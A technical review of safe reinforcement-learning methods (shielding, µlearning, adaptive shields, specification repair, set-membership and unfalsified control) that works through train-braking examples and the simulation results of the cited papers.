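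The theorem requires the environment to be compatible with the specification, which means that the plant permits every real transition for the true values of the unknowns and that the observations follow the stated noise distribution. The specification includes the constants F and k, so the theorem does not apply if a stretch of track changes slope faster than k allows, however many readings the train has taken. The theorem also assumes that the controller knows its own state exactly, and allows noise only in observations of the unknowns. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors complement it by handling errors in the measured state itself.

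### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation with three kinds of agent. One had no shield, one had the adaptive shield, and one had a shield whose bounds stayed at their worst-case values. All three agents received the inferred bounds, so the last two differed only in whether the shield used them.

In the first study, Sisyphean Train, a train repeatedly approaches a station on one fixed hill. In Versatile Train, the track changes from episode to episode. In Crossing the River, a robot with a lamp searches for a bridge at night. In Revisiting ACAS X, named after an aircraft collision avoidance system, a plane must avoid an intruder that may or may not be following the avoidance rules. The table gives average returns (total rewards) after training and the unshielded agent's crashes.

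| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Versatile Train, varied slope and little noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Versatile Train, even slope and much noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
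| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither shielded agent crashed. The adaptive shield also recovered much or all of the reward that the fixed one lost. The figures are averages over only three random seeds, so small differences, such as 3.9 versus 4.2, mean little.

The first study used uniform noise of at most 0.3 m/s² and compared two standard inequalities for bounding the error of an average. Hoeffding's inequality gave the return of 7.0 in the table, while Chebyshev's gave 5.4, no better than the fixed shield. At the budget used for each inference, about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, Hoeffding's margin for 20 readings is about 0.37 m/s². Chebyshev's is over 70 m/s², far above the known limit of 3 m/s² on the slope's effect. But because the noise never exceeds 0.3 m/s², a single reading with a margin of 0.3 m/s² would have given a tighter bound than either inequality without using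 any of the budget.

In the second study, the agent had to learn when to combine readings. On varied slopes with little noise, a fixed rule that used new readings at every step scored 9.6, and one that waited 20 steps scored 8.5. On even slopes with a lot of noise, the every-step rule scored 6.4 and the 20-step rule scored 8.7. The learned policy scored 9.1 in both settings, so it adapted to the noise, although the every-step rule beat it on the varied slopes.

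In the river example, the safety property depends on something the robot doesn't know, the location of the bridge, because it may cross only there. The robot with the fixed shield never crossed, but the one with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge. It was not programmed to search this way, but learned to because no other behaviour led to the reward. In contrast, Fulton and Platzer's active algorithm forces experiments at a set rate.

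The aircraft study uses two discrete models, one in which the intruder follows the rules and one in which it may do anything. The plane can gather two independent pieces of evidence, each with a 10⁻⁴ probability of wrongly indicating that an intruder is compliant. The allowed error probability is 10⁻⁷, so one piece is not enough. Together, the two have an error probability of 10⁻⁸, which is low enough to rule out the second model and permit a gentler manoeuvre. The method is the same as for any finite candidate set, except that a statistical test replaces the exact contradiction.

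### How the budget adds up

The Sisyphean train had a budget of 10⁻³ for its entire training. In the other studies, each episode had a fresh budget of 10⁻⁷, so the overall bound is 10⁻⁷ times the number of episodes. Training lasted 400,000 steps. The Versatile Train's episodes had at most 100 steps, so there were at least 4,000 of them and the overall bound is at least 4 × 10⁻⁴. The aircraft's episodes had at most 40 steps, so there were at least 10,000 and the bound is at least 10⁻³. With the same budget per journey, a rail network running a million journeys a day would have a bound of 0.1 expected failures per day, or one every ten days.

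The real failure rate can be much lower than the theorem's bound, because a false bound leads to a crash only if the agent also drives close to the limit. Feng and colleagues tested larger budgets to see when crashes would appear. On even slopes with high noise, a budget of 0.1 per episode led to 124 crashes in training on average, while the theorem allows for 400 or more. The average was 0.3 at a budget of 10⁻³, and there were no crashes at 10⁻⁵ or below. A smaller budget also reduces reward. In the aircraft study, the return fell from 10.1 at a budget of 0.1 to 6.0 at 10⁻⁹.

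The shield increased training time by 2.5% to 14.3%, adding at most 2.44 milliseconds per step, in unoptimised Python. Combining readings took most of this time, and the guard itself is a single formula.

### Shields that learn the dynamics

Feng and colleagues need an expert to write a model of the plant and prove an invariant. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) requires neither. It assumes only that some hidden parameter, such as friction or mass, determines the dynamics, which are otherwise unknown.

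Their shield predicts the next state with a function encoder, a weighted sum of neural networks trained beforehand:

predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a).

The networks gᵢ stay fixed during operation. The weights bᵢ come from a least-squares fit to recent transitions, which is quick to compute, so the predictions can adapt to a change in friction without retraining. The weights describe the current dynamics in a few numbers, and the agent receives them as an extra input.

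Conformal prediction sets the margin around the prediction from past errors, without assuming that they are normally distributed. With t past errors sorted from smallest to largest and a permitted failure rate of δ, the margin is the error at position ⌈(t + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. For 99 past errors and δ = 5%, this is the 95th. The next error then stays within the margin with probability at least 95%, provided that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Because changing dynamics can violate this condition, Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the margin as it runs.

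Without an assumed noise distribution, guaranteeing a very small failure rate takes a lot of data. At δ = 10⁻⁷, the formula gives a finite margin only after almost ten million past errors. Feng and colleagues reach that level with 25 readings because they assume that the normal distribution holds even in its far tail, which 25 readings cannot confirm.

The guarantees differ just as much. Kwon and colleagues prove a link between the shield's prediction errors and bounds on the average cost rate, which is the long-run share of steps with a violation. A system that satisfies a limit of 1% and makes one decision per second may still commit 864 violations a day, indefinitely. In Feng and colleagues' theorem, a budget of 1% means a 99% chance that no violation ever happens. The first kind of limit may suit a robot that sometimes brushes against a soft obstacle, but a train that must not pass e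 needs the second.

Kwon and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot tasks from a standard safety benchmark, including some with hidden parameters outside the training range. They report fewer violations and a better balance between reward and safety than with the methods they compared it to, with a modest increase in running time. These results are evidence only about the tasks tested, whereas Feng and colleagues' theorem covers every environment that fits the specification.

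The problem in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, by Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, is closer to the river crossing. The dynamics are known up to a disturbance, but the safety requirement changes as a robot with limited vision discovers new obstacles. The designers list all the possible requirements in advance, and the shield adapts when a different one applies. Preparing the shield took a few minutes. Each adaptation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and computing a new shield from scratch was up to five times slower. The slowest adaptations would take too long for a train that has to decide every second.

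## What happens when every candidate model is wrong or the environment changes?

The safety theorem for µlearning assumes that at least one candidate model stays accurate throughout the task. Otherwise, the controller can rule out every candidate while the system is moving, or keep using a wrong one without detecting the error. Either can happen with a train if the engineers' list of candidate models doesn't include its true braking rate.

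### An empty candidate set permits everything

Suppose the train from the earlier example, with candidate braking rates of 4, 2 and 1 m/s², is travelling at 10 m/s with 60 m left, and its true braking rate is 1.5 m/s². The strictest guard forces it to brake, and after one second its speed is 8.5 m/s, which fits none of the three models, so the candidate set is empty.

The 2019 listing by Fulton and Platzer then computes the allowed actions with this line:

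`avail = {a ∈ A : ∀ m ∈ M, m.safe(s_curr, a)}`

An action stays available if it passes the controller monitor of every model in M. When M is empty, there is no monitor to reject an action, so the condition is vacuously true and every action stays available. Fulton and Platzer's formal definition of a µlearning process contains the same condition, so the problem is in the definition as well as the code.

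One reading has thus taken the train from the strictest guard to no guard. The train is 50.75 m from e and could stop in about 24 m. But an agent rewarded for speed may accelerate for two seconds, which brings the train to 12.5 m/s with 29.75 m left. The train would then need 52.1 m to stop and would pass e by more than 22 m. The guard also never returns, because the algorithm only removes models.

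The program should check whether the set of candidate models is empty before it computes the allowed actions, and take a fallback action if it is. An empty set is also a useful alarm. If the monitors and measurements are exact, an accurate model never leaves the set, so an empty set proves that no candidate was accurate.

### A wrong model that survives

Engineers can make empty sets rarer by giving the model monitors some tolerance, but then a wrong model can pass. Suppose the true braking rate is 1.9 m/s² and the monitors accept speeds within 0.2 m/s of the prediction. After one second of braking from 10 m/s, the speed is 8.1 m/s. Only the model with B = 2 passes, because it predicts 8 m/s, so the controller is left with one wrong model.

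That model gives a stopping distance of 25 m from 10 m/s, but the train needs 26.3 m. If it starts braking at the last permitted moment, it overruns by 1.3 m, or by 5.3 m from 20 m/s. Each second of braking adds an error of only 0.1 m/s, so a monitor that compares neighbouring readings never rejects the model.

The guard must therefore allow for the same deviation as the monitor. With 1.8 m/s² in the guard, the calculated stopping distance is 27.8 m, which is enough. Widening only the monitor's tolerance stops the alarms without making the train safer. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, similarly warns that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

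### Speculating after a mismatch

Fulton and Platzer deliberately designed justified speculative control, their 2018 single-model method, to permit every action after a mismatch. Unlike a µlearning controller with no candidate models left, it keeps its model, so its restrictions return as soon as a transition fits that model again.

The argument for speculating is that a proof about the wrong physics gives no reason to obey its guards. If a train's brakes have failed completely, a model that permits only braking rules out actions that might help, such as reversing the motor. But losing the proof doesn't make all actions equally risky. The train with a true braking rate of 1.5 m/s² has a wrong model, but it should still brake.

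Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which the following car could brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. They trained a policy with Q-learning and ran it from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. In a further test, the simulation shifted the relative position of the cars by −2 units with a probability of 5%, a disturbance the model did not allow for. The table shows how many starting states led to a crash, to losing the car in front, or to following it steadily.

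| Training steps | Method | Accurate model: crash / lost / steady | 5% disturbances: crash / lost / steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | speculative control | 0 / 12,559 / 289 | 3 / 12,539 / 306 |
| 1,000 | ordinary Q-learning | 10,644 / 2,162 / 42 | 10,950 / 1,745 / 153 |
| 10,000 | speculative control | 0 / 12,538 / 310 | 7 / 12,502 / 339 |
| 10,000 | ordinary Q-learning | 10,462 / 2,291 / 95 | 10,546 / 2,215 / 87 |
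| 100,000 | speculative control | 0 / 12,375 / 473 | 5 / 12,359 / 484 |
| 100,000 | ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 / 2,284 / 72 | 10,561 / 2,242 / 45 |

As the theorem predicts, there were no crashes with an accurate model. With disturbances, there were 3, 7 and 5 crashing states, all of which Fulton and Platzer attribute to the injected faults. Ordinary Q-learning had more than 10,000.

The paper's text also claims that speculative control led to significantly fewer "fall behind" states, in which the car loses the one in front. The table shows the reverse, with 12,559 such states after 1,000 steps with speculative control and 2,162 without it. The text is correct that speculative control found more steady states. In effect, the car lost the one in front in most of the cases where it would otherwise have crashed. This is far safer, but a cruise control has little practical use if it loses the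 car in front from 96% of its starting states.

The disturbance test was also easy for this method because a sudden shift contradicts the model for only one transition. The model then fits again, and the restrictions return. In the 2019 test, the unknown multiplier kept contradicting the model, and the same method often crashed.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that rewards the agent during speculation for returning to modeled states. They converted the monitor's true-or-false conditions into a distance from the model and used that distance as the objective. With this variant, the number of crashing states was 2 instead of 3 at a disturbance rate of 5%, 16 instead of 18 at 25%, and 34 instead of 41 at 50%. They report no repeated runs, so even the largest difference may be due to chance, and they call their experiments preliminary.

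Rewarding agreement with the model can even be harmful. Suppose the train's only model assumes a braking rate of B = 2 m/s², but the true rate is 1.5 m/s². Each second of braking leaves the train 0.5 m/s faster than predicted, while acceleration matches the prediction exactly. An agent rewarded for matching the model would learn to accelerate rather than brake.

### What a fallback action can still guarantee

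ModelPlex is a more cautious approach that starts a fail-safe action when an observation doesn't fit the model. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety only if they know a limit on how far the real motion can deviate from the model between measurements. Without that limit, they say, the fail-safe action gives "best-effort mitigation" of the risk. They also ask how much safety margin a system needs for its fail-safe actions to work every time.

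Full braking is a safe fallback for the train if the true braking rate is at least as high as the lowest rate whose guard the train has satisfied all along. Full braking after the reading of 8.5 m/s is safe because B = 1 was still a candidate until then, so the train had kept enough room to stop at a rate of 1 m/s². If the true rate were 0.8 m/s², the same fallback would fail.

Proving a broad reserve model, such as "the brakes deliver at least 1 m/s²", may not help if the controller uses it only when the candidate set is empty, because by then the train may have left the states that the model covers. Suppose the train has measured a braking rate of 2 m/s² and is travelling at 8 m/s with 51 m left. The guard for B = 2 lets it accelerate, and a second later it is travelling at 10 m/s with 42 m left. Under the reserve model it would need 50 m to stop, so if the braking rate has dropped to 1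 m/s², the train overruns by 8 m.

The reserve model guarantees safety only if the train obeys its guard from the beginning. If the reserve model assumes a braking rate of 1 m/s², the train loses everything it gained by ruling out B = 1. A reserve model that assumes a rate of at least 1.5 m/s² is less restrictive. Its guard requires 42.3 m at 8 m/s, so it also permits the acceleration with 51 m left. At 10 m/s, the train then has 42 m left and needs 33.3 m to stop. It is protected if the braking rate drops from 2 to 1.5 m/s², but not if it drops to 1 m/s².

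### Retreating to where the model still holds

A controller can also act before its model has failed outright. This is the approach of Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. They treat everything the model leaves out as an unknown disturbance d(x), which depends on the state x, and assume a bound on it. From the bound they compute a safety function V(x). It gives the margin that the system can keep forever if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as its bound allows. For a train with a braking rate of at least b, this is

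V = e − x − v²/(2b),

the track left over after a worst-case stop. While V is positive the learning agent may do anything, and when V reaches zero the controller takes the safe action.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound only has to hold in every state where V equals some level α, which can be any level no higher than the current V. The safe actions then keep V from falling below α, because the motion is continuous and V would have to pass through α first. For example, if b is correct whenever the train has exactly 20 m to spare, then a train with 30 m to spare can brake and will never have less than 20 m, even if b is wrong at 5 m. A controller that acts early therefore has more levels at which its model might still hold.

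To decide when to act, they estimate d with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers a whole function from noisy readings and attaches a standard deviation to each estimate. In their flights the bound is the interval that contains d(x) with 95% probability. Computing V from a new bound can take seconds or minutes, so between these computations the controller checks whether new readings still support the old bound. With one disturbance, the check is

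λ(x) = Φ((d₊ − m)/s) − Φ((d₋ − m)/s).

Here d₋ and d₊ are the ends of the old bound, m and s are the new mean and standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the bound runs from −1 to 1 m/s² and new readings give m = 0.8 and s = 0.4. Then λ = Φ(0.5) − Φ(−4.5), or about 69%. If the engineers have set a threshold of 80%, the controller takes the safe action even though V is positive. The agent regains control if λ rises back above the threshold. Unlike µlearning, this method rules nothing out permanently.

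This local check guarantees only that the safe action keeps V from falling at the current moment with probability at least λ. Fisac and colleagues also describe a global check, which uses the probability that the bound holds along a whole level of V. It would limit the probability of ever leaving the safe states. The flights used the local check because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points jointly, too few for a useful estimate over many levels.

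They tested it on small quadrotor helicopters that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. In one flight, the controller replaced its cautious initial bound with one computed from 10 seconds of data, which was too optimistic. The readings soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the check kept the quadrotor away from the ground until a better bound, computed from 20 seconds of data, was ready. In another test, they switched on a fan that the model did not include, angled so that its effect was strongest near the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but when the check was on, it turned back and avoided the area for the rest of the flight.

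Turning back worked because the disturbance was weaker higher up, where the model still held. A train on wet rails has no such region ahead of it. It is safe once it stops, but to stop it must rely on the brakes whose strength is in doubt.

### A model ruled out yesterday may be true today

The fan changed the environment mid-flight, and µlearning cannot restore a ruled-out model after such a change. Suppose the rails are dry in the morning and braking rules out B = 1. In the afternoon, rain lowers the braking rate from 2 to 1 m/s². B = 1 is now correct, but it is no longer in the set, so the train relies on the guard for B = 2. The next time the train brakes, it rules out B = 2 too, which leaves the set empty.

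This does not contradict the theorem, because neither model was accurate for the whole day. A model that allows any rate from 1 to 2 m/s² in each cycle would have been accurate, but it has the strict guard. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield has the same difficulty, because its lower bound on the braking rate can rise but never fall. Kwon and colleagues assume that friction and other hidden parameters change only between episodes.

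Fulton and Platzer handle change between the stages of a task by restoring the full candidate set whenever a stage ends. This requires every state in which a stage can end to be a safe starting state for every stage that can follow. A train that stops at stations easily meets this requirement, because a stationary train that has not passed e satisfies the initial condition for any braking rate. Its controller can therefore restore all three models before the train departs.

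A moving train cannot always reset to a model with weaker braking. At 10 m/s with 42 m left, it fails the initial condition for B = 1, which requires 50 m. One second of braking at 2 m/s² would bring it to 8 m/s with 33 m left, and B = 1 then requires only 32 m. But if the braking rate has already dropped to 1 m/s², the train reaches 9 m/s with 32.5 m left and needs 40.5 m. The train therefore has to brake enough to meet the initial condition for B = 1 while the old model is still true.

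Fulton and Platzer tested resetting in a simulation in which a car first crosses an intersection with another car in it and then meets a pedestrian who may or may not step into a crosswalk. The car gets no information about the pedestrian in the first stage, so it has to approach the crosswalk with all the pedestrian models in the set. Fulton and Platzer present the test as showing that resetting extends the guarantee to tasks with several stages, and give no crash or reward figures for it.

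Stages end at points the designers know in advance, but rain can start at any time. Engineers could also reset the set of candidate models at regular intervals, for example every ten minutes. The theorem would then need one accurate model for each interval instead of one for the whole journey, and the train would have to meet all the initial conditions at each reset. If the rain starts two minutes after a reset, the train is unprotected for the next eight minutes.

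A Gaussian process can do this gradually. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an extra input, so that old readings count for less, just as readings from distant states do. If the correlation between values t minutes apart is exp(−t²/200), an exact reading reduces the standard deviation of the current value by about 20% after ten minutes and by only 1% after twenty. As readings age, the bound widens and the controller becomes more cautious until it takes new ones. This suits slow changes, but the published flights did not test it.

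### Repairing the assumptions

Restoring old models doesn't help if the environment does something that none of them allowed. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, let the controller rewrite its specification while it is running. Their shields work with discrete facts instead of differential equations. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". One of their examples is a pump in a mine:

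```
guarantee 1:   high water → pump on at the next step
guarantee 2:   methane → pump off at the next step
assumption 1:  after two steps of pumping, the water is no longer high
assumption 2:  high water and methane never occur together
```

If high water and methane do occur together, the guarantees contradict each other and no action satisfies both. The original shield's behaviour is then undefined. A program called the environment checker detects the violation, pauses normal operation and starts a repair:

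1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what happened. Here it can remove assumption 2.
2. A synthesis program checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees.
3. If not, the synthesis program produces a strategy by which the environment could break them, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until that strategy no longer counts as a failure. This may take several rounds.
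4. The synthesis program computes a new shield.

In the mine, guarantee 1 becomes "high water and no methane → pump on at the next step". Weakening guarantee 2 instead would also have resolved the contradiction, but the pump could then have ignited the methane. The logic alone does not determine which guarantee to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues chose guarantee 1 because pumping in methane is highly dangerous.

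They prove that the repaired assumptions permit the observed events, that a controller can meet the repaired guarantees, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stronger than before. µlearning never changes its safety property, whereas a repair may keep the system running by weakening the guarantees. For example, the repaired shield may let the mine flood while methane is present. For a train at 10 m/s with 60 m left and a braking rate of 0.8 m/s², no repair could preserve x ≤ e, and the best remaining guarantee would be that the train stops within 2.5 m after e.

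In the pump simulation, a shield that enforced both original guarantees wherever possible succeeded in every training episode but failed in every test episode, where high water and methane could coincide. The adaptive shield succeeded in every test episode, where success meant satisfying the repaired guarantees. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also succeeded every time, but its average return was −1,018, lower than the −765 achieved by the learning agent with the adaptive shield.

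The other test used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. In the test version, the oxygen falls twice as fast once 48 units are left. Shields built for the normal rate almost always failed. The adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out, and dropped only the goals of reaching divers at certain depths. Its average return was 58.8, compared with 75.6 for a shield repaired in advance, but the standard errors of 20 and 14 are too large for the difference to mean much.

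The change in the oxygen rate came early enough for a repair to help. Under the specification, the submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it can surface from the maximum depth of 92 in 23 steps. At the faster rate, surfacing uses 46 of the 48 remaining units of oxygen. If the change had come with 40 units of oxygen left, a submarine at maximum depth would have run out whatever the repaired shield did. As with the wet rails, a correct adaptation can't help if the system has already used up its margin.

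Some assumptions can never trigger a repair. To guarantee that the pump eventually clears high water, Georgescu and colleagues have to assume that the mine is free of methane for two consecutive steps infinitely often. No finite record contradicts this, because the next methane-free period could always be about to start. The checker can only warn that none has occurred for a long time.

Another limitation is that repairs can only weaken the assumptions, so a shield that has adapted to a temporary change remains cautious after the change ends. µlearning has the opposite problem, since each model it removes permits more actions, and those actions stay permitted. Georgescu and colleagues add that repairs can become slow for large specifications, and that discrete facts may not adequately describe systems with rich continuous dynamics.

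### When the environment changes faster than the controller can adapt

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes comparing how fast a controller will need to adapt to a forecast change with how fast it can adapt. It argues that if the environment changes faster than the controller can adapt, a period of unsafe behaviour may be unavoidable unless other protection takes over. A controller could therefore use a forecast to become cautious before its measurements show that it needs to.

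A shield can also adjust its margins to the situation. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) bases the adjustment on signals such as traffic density and on the unused part of an allowance for unsafe events. This allowance limits the accumulated amount of unsafe behavior, whereas Feng and colleagues' safety budget limits the probability of failure. Across four driving simulations, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 for an unshielded agent to 0.0069 with the shield, so collisions were about twelve times rarer but still happened. The average covers both stable and changing conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling change.

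Suppose rain lowers the train's braking rate from 2 to 1 m/s² over five minutes. If the train brakes only every ten minutes, its last reading may be too high by the full 1 m/s². If it tests its brakes once a minute, the rate falls by 0.2 m/s² between tests, and a guard that assumes 0.25 m/s² less than the last reading allows for the drop both between tests and during the stop. But if the train runs onto a stretch covered in wet leaves, the rate can drop within a second, too quickly for any schedule of tests. *Who Improves the Robot?* likewise excludes abrupt changes beyond the assumed disturbance bounds from its guarantee.

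## What has control theory proved about discarding models that data contradict?

Control engineers were using data to rule out models decades before Fulton and Platzer did. Much of their theory can be explained with a system simpler than the train. A single number x measures how far something is from its target, such as how far a balanced pole leans, and it changes according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

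The controller chooses u, the factor a is constant but unknown, and w is a disturbance of limited size. If a is greater than 1, the lean grows at every step unless the controller counteracts it.

### Cutting away parameters

Set-membership identification keeps every value of a that is consistent with the data. Suppose |w| is at most 0.1, x(t) = 1 and u(t) = 0, and the next reading is x(t+1) = 0.8. The disturbance was then 0.8 − a, so a lies between 0.7 and 0.9. If u stays at zero and the following reading is 0.6, then 0.8a lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so a lies between 0.625 and 0.875. Only values from 0.7 to 0.875 are consistent with both readings, and control theorists call this range the consistent set. It is the equivalent of µlearning's candidate set, but it is a continuous range instead of a list.

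Each reading confines a to an interval of width 0.2/|x|. At x = 2 the width is 0.1, but at x = 0.1 it is 2, which is usually too wide to be useful. A controller that keeps x near zero, as intended, therefore gets little information about a.

The set also need not shrink to a point. If a is 0.8 and every disturbance is zero, readings taken at x = 1 always give the same interval, from 0.7 to 0.9. One disturbance of 0.1 and another of −0.1 would leave only 0.8. The set therefore shrinks faster when the disturbance comes close to its limits more often. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets for Control Dynamics via Set Membership* (2023) derives a rate for linear systems, assuming independent random disturbances with a known bound. In *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, Xu and Li (2024) extend such rates to disturbances bounded by any convex set, meaning one that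 contains the straight line between any two of its points. Engineers can also choose inputs that make the set shrink, much as active model discrimination chooses inputs to tell apart the models on a list. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) aims to reach a chosen accuracy this way with a finite amount of data.

As with µlearning, safety doesn't depend on the speed of learning, because the true value stays in the set if the bound on the disturbance is correct. If the bound is wrong, a single reading can rule out the true value. For example, suppose the assumed bound is 0.1, but the true a is 0.8 and the disturbance is 0.15. The reading from x = 1 is then 0.95, and the method rules out every a below 0.85, including the true one.

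### Why data can refute a model but not confirm it

In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) consider models with both additive noise and perturbations, which are bounded changes to the system's own response. Additive noise alone cannot explain why a system that should be stable becomes unstable, but a perturbation can. Smith and Doyle test whether some permitted combination of noise and perturbation would have produced the recorded data exactly.

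For the scalar system, let the model be a = 0.8 + δ, where the perturbation δ and the noise w are each at most 0.1 in size. The reading of 0.95 is 0.15 above the prediction for δ = 0 and w = 0. This reading cannot show whether the excess comes from noise, a perturbation or both. Smith and Doyle look for the smallest perturbation and noise that together explain it. Here each is 0.075, or 75% of what the model allows, so the reading does not contradict the model. A reading of 1.05 would require 125% of what the model allows and would therefore refute it.

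This percentage is more informative than a model monitor's yes-or-no result. Smith and Doyle suggest tracking the size of the required noise and perturbation during operation to detect faults, since a slow rise may indicate wear and a jump may indicate a sudden failure. A µlearning controller could use the same number as a warning that its last candidate model is close to failing, before the candidate set is empty.

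No matter how many readings a model explains, the next experiment may refute it. Smith and Doyle consider the term "model validation" misleading because it is "never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it".

Smith and Doyle's test uses measurements in the frequency domain, where a signal is a sum of oscillations. They proposed it both for removing unsuitable models from a group of candidates and for checking a model continuously during operation. *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) works with readings in time order and reduces the question of whether data contradict a model to convex feasibility problems or linear programs, which computers can solve efficiently. ModelPlex's model monitors perform the same check for hybrid programs. The falsification half of µlearning was therefore well established by 2019.

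### Discarding controllers instead of models

In *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, Safonov and Tsao (1997) use recorded data, without a plant model, to discard control laws that fail a performance requirement, possibly before anyone has used them.

Data recorded under one control law can test another through a hypothetical reference signal. Suppose every candidate law has the form u = r − kx, where u is the command, x is the measured state, r is a reference that an operator supplies, and k differs between laws. For any recorded x and u, the equation gives r = u + kx. If the operator had supplied that reference, the candidate would have issued the recorded commands, and the system would have responded as it did. The data are therefore a valid test of the candidate, whatever the system is.

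Suppose the true factor is a = 2, there is no disturbance, and the law k = 0.5 runs with r = 0 from x = 1. The state goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25. The requirement is that |x| never exceeds the largest reference so far by more than 1.

| Law | References that would explain the record | Verdict on the record | Actual behaviour with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 0, 0 | fails at x = 1.5 | x grows by half each step |
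| k = 2 | 1.5, 2.25 | passes | x reaches 0 in one step |
| k = −1 | −1.5, −2.25 | passes | x triples each step |

The test correctly rejects the first law and keeps the second without running it. But it also keeps the third, which is worse than the first. Safonov writes in *Publications, Reports and Other Links* that the system automatically replaces a falsified controller with one not yet falsified. If it picks the third law, k = −1, the state goes from 2.25 to 6.75 before the requirement fails.

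A poorly chosen requirement can hide the problem permanently. Suppose the engineers judge laws only by the size of their commands, and one candidate has k = 0. With r = 0, this law never issues a command, so its score stays perfect while x doubles at every step. Later work on unfalsified control therefore introduced cost detectability. A performance measure is cost-detectable for a set of laws if, for any plant, the score of the final law in use stays bounded exactly when the data show no sign of instability.

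Without cost detectability, a proof that the system eventually stops replacing controllers doesn't establish stability, since it may stop at k = 0. If the condition holds and at least one law in the list works, the system cannot settle on a law that lets x grow forever. But cost detectability doesn't prevent the system from using k = −1 along the way, or limit how large x becomes in the meantime.

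A destabilising controller can be detected sooner if it makes the state grow faster. *A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control* (2024) classifies a controller as destabilising if the output is larger than a stable system's initial transient and its response to noise and inputs could produce. The method has to assume that every unstable combination of system and controller has a growth factor that exceeds 1 by at least some fixed amount. At a factor of 1.0001 per step, for example, the state would take almost 7,000 steps to double.

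### Switching without discarding

Supervisory switching, which Morse, Hespanha and Liberzon helped develop, uses a list of models but never removes any. A supervisor adds up each model's squared prediction errors and uses the controller designed for the model with the lowest total. One unlucky reading cannot eliminate the accurate model, because the supervisor can still select it later if its total becomes the lowest.

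A supervisor that keeps changing its choice of controller can cause instability, because switching between stable systems is not necessarily stable (*Adaptive Control*, 2024). Suppose the state consists of two numbers, p and q. Under the first controller, the next p is 2q and the next q is 0, while under the second, the next p is 0 and the next q is 2p. Either controller alone brings both numbers to zero within two steps. But if the supervisor starts with the first controller at p = 0 and q = 1 and then alternates at every step, the nonzero number doubles each time.

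With hysteresis, the supervisor keeps its current model until that model's total is clearly worse than the lowest one, for example 50% higher. The switching must end if the list of models is finite, all totals start above zero and at least one total stays bounded. A model has the lowest total when the supervisor picks it, and at least 1.5 times the lowest when the supervisor drops it. The lowest total cannot fall in between, because squared errors only add up, so the dropped model's total must have grown by at least 50%. For example, if all totals start at 0.1 and the accurate model's total never exceeds 2, the supervisor never picks a model whose total is above 2, so it can pick each model at most eight times.

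The argument fails if noise persists. If the accurate model is off by 0.1 at every reading, its total grows by 0.01 each time and passes 2 after 190 readings. *Adaptive Control* says that switching stops after a finite time if one model matches the plant perfectly and the measurements have no noise, but may not stop otherwise.

### Acting on one consistent model

Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, combine strict falsification with a controller that trusts one model at a time. In outline, their algorithm is:

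```
at every step:
  1. add the latest transition to the data
  2. θ := a parameter that is consistent with all the data,
     chosen so that θ moves as little as possible over time
  3. take the action that a controller designed for θ would take
```

They count a mistake whenever a step violates a stated requirement, such as |x| ≤ 1, and they bound the total number of mistakes over an unlimited run. The bound needs two ingredients. The first is a control design that tolerates small errors. If the parameters it receives are always within ρ of the truth, it makes at most M mistakes in total. The second is a selection rule that moves θ only when the data require it. Over any period, the total movement of θ must be at most γ times the distance between the old and the new consistent set. The theorem then states that

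total mistakes ≤ M · (2γD/ρ + 1),

where D is the diameter of the original parameter set. With M = 3, γ = 1, D = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 51 mistakes.

The proof divides the run into phases during which θ moves only a little. The last θ of a phase is consistent with everything the system has done up to that point, so the phase looks exactly like a run in which that θ was the true parameter and the controller received slightly wrong parameters. The control design makes at most M mistakes in such a run. The total movement of θ is limited, so the number of phases is too.

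The argument does not require θ to approach the true parameter. A wrong θ can stay in use forever, but only if no data contradict it, and then the controller performs about as well as if θ were correct. Ho and colleagues also prove a bound on the mistakes in any shorter period, based on how much the consistent set shrinks during that period.

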